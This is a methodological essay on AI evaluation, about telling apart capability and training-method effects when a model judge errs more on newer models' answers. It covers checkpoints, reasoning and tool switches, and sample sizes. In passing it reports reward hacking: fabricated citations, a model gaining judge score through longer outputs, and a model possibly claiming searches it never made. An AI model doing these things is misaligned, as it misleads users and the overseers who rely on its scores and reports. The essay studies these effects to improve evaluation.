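Suppose the judge's error rate averages 10 points higher for the new models, and individual models scatter around the fitted line by about 2 points. The standard error of the 10-point gap is only 1.6 points, so the evaluator can be confident that the gap exists. But the standard errors of the shares due to capability and method are 4.0 and 4.3 points. With so few models, if each share were estimated at 5 points, its 95 per cent interval would extend about 13 points in either direction, so the data would be compatible with either capability or method explaining the whole gap.

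Adding models from the same two ranges helps slowly, because it takes seven times as many models to make up for the correlation. Making the ranges overlap helps much faster. If the evaluator replaces the old model at 45 with one at 60, and the new model at 65 with one at 50, the correlation drops to 0.52 and the variance inflation factor to 1.4.

Without overlap, the answer also depends on the shape of the curve. If the judge errs on 20 per cent of pairs from every old model and 30 per cent from every new one, the regression estimates no effect of capability and attributes all 10 points to method. But a judge that makes more errors once capability passes some threshold between 50 and 60 would produce the same six error rates. No statistical adjustment can settle this, because there is no model in the range where the two explanations predict different error rates.

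### When training method raises the capability score

All of these comparisons assume that the capability score means the same thing for old and new models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give good reason to doubt this. They compared 56 base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, using a regression similar to the one above, with pretraining compute in place of capability and the benchmark score in place of the judge's errors. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a knowledge test, and 19 points higher on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

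They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models fell to about half a point on each test and was not statistically significant. Older models improved far more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar data.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this *training on the test task*. A developer might add question-and-answer examples to pretraining, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a particularly direct method that ranks web documents by similarity to benchmark examples. Training on the test task differs from cheating, in which the test questions themselves end up in the training data.

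Two further experiments support the explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models, which then beat their untouched versions by 9 and 22 points, recreating the gaps. Giving both sets the same further practice removed them. The researchers also changed the format of ARC, a set of school science questions. Newer and older models did equally well when each possible answer was scored by how likely the model was to write it, but the newer models led by 12 points when asked to choose from a list of options, as in MMLU. The questions were the same, so the newer models probably had more practice with multiple choice rather than more knowledge of science.

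A change of training method can therefore raise the score used for matching. Suppose an old model and a new one both score 50, but after equal practice the old one scores 65 and the new one 52. Matching on the original scores pairs the new model with an older model that can do considerably more. If the judge performs differently on the two, the evaluator might attribute the whole difference to training method, even though the models were not equally capable.

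### How much practice to give

Equal practice is hard to arrange. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on a standard test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. An evaluator could therefore make two models look matched or unmatched by changing the practice material.

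Wang and Heckel propose reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then attempts the remaining questions many times and gets a reward when its answer matches the majority vote of its attempts, so the training needs no further labels. The choice of the initial question changed the results by less than 1 point. To check for overfitting, they trained models on half of a test and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half.

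Wang and Heckel applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After the extra training, the lead almost disappeared, except for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which kept an advantage. They suggest that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning in a way that practice doesn't.

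The other 27 points may reflect more than familiarity. Wang and Heckel's procedure is a form of reasoning training, so it may have given the base model an ability that the fine-tuned versions already had. Few people would describe all of R1-Zero's improvement through reinforcement learning as learning the format of a test. If an adjustment trains every model with the new method, it can't measure how much ability that method added.

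The judge also reads what a model writes as released, not what it could write after more practice. An evaluator with access to the weights should therefore measure capability on a practised copy and collect the answers for the judge from the original. Matching models first on the released versions' scores and then on the practised copies' scores shows how much the conclusion depends on which score is used. If the judge does worse on the newer model under both matches, the evidence for an effect of training method is much stronger. If the two matches give different results, the evaluator needs models whose training differs in a known way, because the released models can't show whether the training method had an effect.

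## Controlled comparisons with open models and switches

Open models let the evaluator build comparisons that no developer has released. Some developers publish their models at several stages of training, and anyone with enough computing power can continue training from one of those stages in a different way. Many models, including commercial ones, also have settings that change what they write without further training.

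### One base model with different post-training

The evaluator tests the effect of training method directly by post-training copies of one pretrained model (the *base model*) in different ways and giving every copy the same questions. The copies have the same size and pretraining, so if the judge makes more errors on one copy's answers than on another's, post-training is responsible.

Ettinger and colleagues released *checkpoints*, or saved copies of the model from each training stage, which provide much of what this design needs. An evaluator can run the judge on Olmo 3's answers after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, and see where the judge's errors rise. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the same sequence of checkpoints for several sizes of Olmo 2, so the evaluator can check whether errors rise at the same stage in both generations.

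Ettinger and colleagues also made 7-billion-parameter models called RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the Olmo 3 base model. They trained one version on mathematics, another on code, and another on following precise instructions. Differences between the versions' answers should come mainly from the choice of training problems.

The choice of training topics can matter a lot. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write step-by-step instructions for everyday goals, such as making glazed nuts in a slow cooker. A judge model checks each procedure for mistakes that would stop the reader from reaching the goal, and the score is the percentage of procedures with none. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on different topics. Training on all 14 topics raised the overall score by 10.1 points, training on science alone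 by 9.4, and training on food alone by 5.6. The food-trained copy improved by 8.1 points on food but only 1.9 on science, so in this case the training data mostly changed which tasks the model could do.

Chang and colleagues normally rewarded the model for staying close to the length of a reference answer. In a preliminary run without that reward, Qwen3-8B scored 67.0 instead of 48.6, but its procedures were 53 per cent longer than the references. They attribute the extra points to the judge's preference for longer text. An evaluator who relied on the scores alone would see an 18-point gain in capability that may be mostly a change in length. When a study compares training methods, measuring capability with known answers is safer than using a judge.

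Post-training a model can also change how another model responds to its text. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's chat model, two stages of Tülu 3, and a version DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers. One version replied to a forum post, and another replied to that reply. The researchers counted how often the second reply ended with a hedging phrase such as "perhaps" or "might".

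DeepSeek's version hedged in 34 per cent of its replies to its own text but only 16 per cent of those to Tülu's. The other three versions' hedging rates changed by 6 to 8 percentage points depending on which model wrote the first reply. The size of a training method's effect therefore depends on which model reads the text, even when all the models come from one base. Hedging doesn't measure accuracy, though, and the word list used to detect it agreed only fairly well with a model judge.

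This design can mislead in several ways:

- **The copies may differ in capability.** Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually raises success as well as changing style. The judge's extra errors are the total effect of the new method, and the evaluator has to compare copies with equal success to find the part that doesn't run through capability.
- **A recipe contains many changes.** Zhang and colleagues' four versions differ in algorithm, data and format. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) makes the same point about comparing a released base model with its chat version, and adds experiments that vary fine-tuning and reward training separately.
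- **The published base may not be the true parent.** *Coopshift* (2026) found that the fine-tuned SmolLM2 started from a different version than the published base. InternLM2 has two similar releases, and only one is the parent of its fine-tuned model. Olmo 3's chat version has a related problem, since its fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned reasoning version.
- **The base may already contain some of the new method.** Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and thinking traces into Olmo 3's training before post-training began. Adding reasoning training to this base may change its text less than adding it to an older one.

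### One recipe on successive pretraining checkpoints

The evaluator can also keep post-training fixed and vary how much pretraining came before it. Chang and colleagues did this with Olmo 3 7B. They took checkpoints from 10 per cent of the way through pretraining to the end, gave each one the same fine-tuning followed by the same reinforcement learning, and measured the gain from each step.

Fine-tuning added 3.4 to 5.4 points, depending on the checkpoint. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points at the earliest checkpoint and 20.3 at the last. This difference of 16.8 points is the kind of interaction between scale and method described earlier, but in the model's capability rather than a judge's errors. Chang and colleagues attribute it to fine-tuning mainly shaping surface behaviour and reinforcement learning amplifying abilities from pretraining.

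To apply this design to the judge, the evaluator would post-train an early and a later checkpoint identically, build the judge on answers from the early one, and test it on answers from the later one. Any loss of accuracy would then come from the extra pretraining, including the capability it produced. The result would cover only scaling through longer pretraining, because the parameter count wouldn't change.

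The same recipe doesn't necessarily give two models the same training. In their main reinforcement-learning runs, Chang and colleagues sampled eight attempts per prompt and compared them with one another. If a weak model succeeds 5 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, all eight fail on about 66 per cent of prompts. At a 30 per cent success rate, all eight fail on only 6 per cent. When every attempt fails, the only differences in reward come from format and length. A weak model could therefore learn mostly about form, while a strong one learns to solve problems from the same recipe. If a judge did worse on the stronger model, this difference in what the models learned might be the reason.

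Very early checkpoints also have faults that no released model would have. Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B wrote the wrong number of steps in 22 per cent of procedures when pretraining was 1 per cent complete, 7 per cent when it was 10 per cent complete, and 3 per cent at the end. Evaluators interested in subtle mistakes should therefore start with much later checkpoints. Even a late checkpoint is a poor imitation of an older model, because it was trained on the newer data mixture and, if taken before the end of pretraining, has not gone through the later stages that strengthen mathematics and code.

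### One set of weights with reasoning on or off

Some models have a setting that makes them reason before answering. The evaluator asks the same questions with the setting on and off, changes nothing else, and runs the judge on the final answers. The weights are identical, so neither pretraining nor post-training can explain a difference.

This switch led Huang and colleagues, in their company preprint on emotional support, to withdraw the claim that reasoning harms restraint in giving advice. Across their 11 models, each measured on about 25 conversations, the pooled effect was +0.17 points (95 per cent interval −0.17 to +0.57). The interval rules out an average loss near the two points that their earlier comparison across models had suggested.

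The earlier comparison did not separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models. For example, it compared o3 with the much newer GPT-5.4. In another comparison, Huang and colleagues found that o1 scored 0.85 points above the chat models of its own time, while o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.81 points below those of 2026. The apparent effect of reasoning changed sign depending on which chat models were used for comparison.

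Despite the pooled result, the switch significantly raised restraint in three of the 11 models, by as much as 1.51 points in Qwen3.5-27B, and significantly lowered it in none. An evaluator should check the switch's effect in the model whose answers the judge will read, since an average across models can hide it.

The switch measures only the effect of reasoning before this answer, because the effects of having been trained to reason remain in the weights when the setting is off. If the judge does equally badly in both modes, that training could still be the cause.

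A token limit can also spoil the comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning and allowed 300 tokens per reply. With reasoning on, between 16 and 33 per cent of outputs contained only the reasoning and no reply, probably because many ran out of tokens. The researchers excluded these outputs from their paired tests. In a mathematics test, such exclusions would probably remove the hardest questions from one side, so the evaluator should raise the limit and report how many answers are missing.

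The evaluator also has to decide in advance which part of the output the judge will read. DeepSeek's version of Llama used a hedging phrase in 93 per cent of its full replies, but in only 22 per cent of their final paragraphs.

### One model with tools on or off

To test the effect of a tool such as a calculator, the evaluator runs the same model on the same questions with and without it. For the run without the tool, the evaluator should remove both the tool and its description from the prompt. Leaving a broken tool in place would add a new problem, since Williams and colleagues found that tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

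This measures the total effect of access to the tool, but that effect can have a misleading cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge picks the wrong answer in 10 per cent of pairs where the mistake is a slip in arithmetic and in 40 per cent where the model set up the problem wrongly. Without a calculator, slips make up 60 per cent of the mistakes, and the judge's error rate is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 40 = 22\%.$$

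With a calculator, slips fall to 10 per cent of the mistakes, and the rate becomes

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 40 = 37\%.$$

The judge appears to get 15 points worse because the calculator removed the mistakes that were easy to spot, although neither kind of mistake has become harder to spot. An evaluator can check this by labelling a sample of mistakes by type and comparing the judge's error rates within each type, with and without the calculator. If those rates stay the same, the tool affects the judge's overall error rate by making the model succeed more often, and the formatting of tool output is probably not the cause.

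A third condition can separate the effect of the information a tool provides from the effect of using the tool. The evaluator turns the tool off but pastes its saved results into the prompt. If the judge does as badly as it did with the tool on, the information and the corrections it allowed are probably responsible. If its performance recovers, the cause is more likely the tool calls themselves or the way the model describes them.

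Turning tools off, like turning reasoning off, doesn't undo the model's training. A model that learned to rely on search may do worse without it than an older model that never had it, or may claim to have looked something up, so its answers with tools off can't substitute for an older model's answers.

### One model under an instruction to write in the older style

The last switch is a prompt that shows the newer model some of the older model's answers and asks it to solve new problems in the same style. The evaluator then runs the unchanged judge on the results. Unlike rewriting finished answers, this also changes how the model writes its working as it solves each problem.

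Before looking at the judge's errors, the evaluator should check that the instruction worked. The model's answers should have moved closer to the older model's in length and vocabulary, which the evaluator can measure with Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the model should still solve about the same share of problems. If that share falls, the instruction has changed capability too. For example, a reasoning model told to write short answers may skip steps it needed.

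If the judge's performance recovers, style is a good explanation for its failure. If it doesn't, the newer model's mistakes may be subtler, or the newer model may have copied the older one's phrasing and headings while keeping some other feature that causes the judge to fail.

When Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to listen and reflect instead of advising, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points, more than the 2.44 points it had fallen from GPT-4.1's score. The same instruction raised GPT-4.1's score by only 0.75 points and may have had no effect, though GPT-4.1 already scored well and had less room to improve. The claim that the instruction more than restored GPT-5's lost points relies mainly on one judge, since two others measured gains of only 1.67 and 1.50 points.

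An instruction can show that a model still has an ability, but not what changed its default behavior. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that the change came from training that rewarded helpfulness too strongly. They write that their historical comparison, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, "cannot disentangle capability gains from RLHF-style training-recency drift". Outsiders can't separate the two because they can't retrain a commercial model with a different form of RLHF.

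Instructions also need a control. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked models 900 questions about law, science and medicine, with and without a request for citations. The request made post-trained models invent many more citations. Because asking for citations also asks for a longer answer, Naboulsi added a prompt that asked only for length. The effects of the two requests differed by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the one fixed in advance. Both results point to a specific effect of asking for citations, but its size is uncertain. An evaluator testing the older style could add an instruction of equal length that asks for an unrelated style.

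The same instruction may affect models differently depending on how they were trained. The effect of asking for citations differed between Naboulsi's base and post-trained models by 47.8 percentage points across 12 checkpoints, and by 41.5 across 15. If the evaluator tests an instruction on one model, the result may not carry over to its successor.

### A full two-by-two experiment

The switches leave the training history in place, so the evaluator needs new post-training runs to fill all four cells of the earlier table. In that invented example, the judge's error rates were 5 and 9 per cent under the old method and 25 and 41 under the new. Olmo 3 7B could supply real models for such a test:

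1. **Train the models.** Take five checkpoints from the later part of pretraining and post-train two copies of each. One copy gets fine-tuning and DPO, and the other gets the same two steps followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics. This produces ten models.
2. **Measure their success.** Give all ten the same set of mathematics problems with known answers.
3. **Choose the four cells.** Find an old-method model and a new-method model that both solve about 40 per cent of the problems, and another two that both solve about 60 per cent. Confirm the matches on new problems.
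4. **Collect the answers.** Use the same prompts, token limit and sampling settings for all four. Where possible, keep only questions on which every model gave at least one right and one wrong answer, and take one pair per question from each.
5. **Build the judge once.** Train it on pairs from the less capable old-method model, then test it on unfamiliar questions from all four.
6. **Build comparison judges.** Train another judge on each model's own answers to see how much of each loss is mismatch.

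The third step is necessary because reinforcement learning raises success. If the evaluator only crossed two checkpoints with two recipes, the new-method models would probably be more capable than the old-method models from the same checkpoint. The matched new-method model will often come from an earlier checkpoint, so it will have had less pretraining. The comparison then holds capability equal and lets compute differ. The ten models also allow the opposite comparison, between two recipes on the same checkpoint, and the evaluator should report both.

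Starting from a published base model saves most of the training cost. Ettinger and colleagues say the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining and the stages just after it took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine. At the same price, nine days on the cluster would cost about $440,000, so post-training ten models of that size would be expensive, and models with 7 billion parameters are far more practical.

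### How many items the interaction needs

The 12-point interaction in the invented table combines four measured error rates, so chance errors from all four add to its uncertainty. For $n$ independent items in each cell, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{n}},$$

where $p_j$ is the judge's error rate in cell $j$. With 400 items per cell,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0475 + 0.0819 + 0.1875 + 0.2419}{400}} \approx 0.037,$$

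or about 3.7 percentage points. The table shows how this changes with the size of the sample. The last column gives the chance that the 95 per cent interval excludes zero if the true interaction is 12 points.

| Items per cell | Standard error (points) | 95% interval around an estimate of 12 | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | −2.7 to 26.7 | 36% |
| 200 | 5.3 | 1.6 to 22.4 | 62% |
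| 400 | 3.7 | 4.7 to 19.3 | 89% |
| 1,600 | 1.9 | 8.3 to 15.7 | Over 99% |

With 100 items per cell, the evaluator would easily detect the new method's 20-point effect on less capable models (standard error 4.8) but would usually miss the interaction. An evaluator who then assumed there was no interaction would expect the next gain in capability to add 10 points of error, the average across the two methods, rather than the 16 measured under the new method.

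Small samples can also inflate estimates. With 100 items per cell, an estimated interaction has to reach 14.7 points before its interval excludes zero. If the true interaction is smaller than that, every positive estimate that passes the test is too large.

Naboulsi's experiment had this problem despite its size. It tested whether post-training raises fabrication most when a real citation is hard to find. With 900 questions and 12 checkpoints, it had a 73 per cent chance of detecting the predicted interaction. Adding three checkpoints raised that chance to 83 per cent. Neither analysis found the interaction, and the second is better evidence that it is small or absent.

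The calculation assumes that the items are independent. Eight pairs from each of 50 questions make 400 pairs, but these contain less information than pairs from 400 different questions, because some questions are hard for every judge. Using the same questions in all four cells can help, because a question's difficulty partly cancels out when the evaluator compares the cells. In that case, the evaluator should calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole questions, keeping each question's results from all four cells together.

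### Variation between training runs

Even with thousands of items, the results apply only to the particular models that produced them. A model trained with the same recipe but a different random seed (the number that sets the order of the data and other chance choices) would write somewhat differently. In one set of experiments, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found standard deviations of 2.7 points between base models with the same data recipe and 2.1 points between post-training seeds, compared with 0.15 points from sampling.

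Suppose the judge's error rate varies by the same 2.1 points between post-training runs. With one model in each cell, this adds a standard error of

$$\sqrt{4 \times 2.1^2} = 4.2$$

points to the interaction. Combined with the 3.7 points from 400 items, the total is 5.6, and the 95 per cent interval around 12 runs from about 1 to 23. Collecting more items can't bring the standard error below 4.2. Three post-training runs per cell, each tested on 400 items, would reduce it to about 3.2.

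The evaluator needs some repeated runs to know how much results vary between runs. With only one model in each cell, the evaluator can't distinguish an unusual run from an interaction.

Variation between base models is an even bigger problem for the 4-point effect of capability under the old method. If the less and more capable models come from separate pretraining runs, their difference has a standard error of 4.8 points, based on the figures above, even before including sampling error from the test items. Using checkpoints from one pretraining run should help, because they share much of that run's random variation. But the conclusion then applies only to that run, so the evaluator would need to repeat the experiment on another base model before generalizing.

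### Whether small open models can stand in for frontier ones

A judge's failure on Olmo 3 7B may be a poor guide to its failure on the most capable commercial models, and some of the evidence above supports this objection. The same reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to a barely trained model's score and 20.3 to a fully pretrained one's, so an evaluator who had measured only the first gain would have greatly underestimated the second.

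The effect of a training change can also depend on model size. Chang and colleagues continued training Olmo 3 on web documents, varying how often certain documents appeared, and then asked the models for the procedures in those documents. Seeing the documents raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by at most 3.3 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by up to 6.1.

The direction of an effect doesn't always hold across models either. Zhang and colleagues found that o3-mini hedged less than GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to hedge slightly more with extended reasoning on. Naboulsi's first three base models invented fewer citations when asked for them, but a 72-billion-parameter Qwen base model invented more. Naboulsi also told models explicitly that they could say they didn't know, but they almost never did. In a separate study of newer frontier models, prompts that allowed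 this answer raised its rate from 0 to 27 per cent. The two studies used different prompts and tasks, but Naboulsi thinks the near-zero rate reflects the smaller, older models in Naboulsi's experiment.

I think this evidence shows that we can't apply a number from a 7-billion-parameter model to a frontier one. Small models can still show whether a change in training method can produce a given failure at all. If reinforcement learning on mathematics makes a judge miss more mistakes in Olmo 3 at equal success, an evaluator can no longer assume that a similar failure on a commercial model comes from capability.

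The evaluator can also test whether the result transfers to a larger model by running the two-by-two experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, using it to predict the interaction at 32 billion parameters, and then measuring the interaction there. If the prediction fails over a less than fivefold increase in size, the evaluator has no good reason to trust a prediction for a much larger model. Success supports cautious extrapolation, but only for methods that both models share.

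Developers could avoid most of the extrapolation by running these designs on their own models. OpenAI did something similar when it compared a controlled pair of models for safe-completions, though at a smaller scale than its flagship. A developer that still has the previous generation's base model and post-training recipe needs only two extra models: the old base with the new recipe, and the new base with the old recipe. Neither requires another pretraining run. The developer could then run an outside evaluator's judge on all four models and publish the error rates without releasing any weights.

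The swap would be imperfect. Developers tune each recipe to its base model, so the old recipe might work badly on the new model for reasons unrelated to capability. The new base may also contain data that prepares it for the new recipe, as Olmo 3's does. The extra runs could be expensive for a company that now uses much of its compute for reinforcement learning. A shorter version of the new recipe would cost less, but the developer would have to show that the judge's errors had stopped changing by the end of that shorter run.
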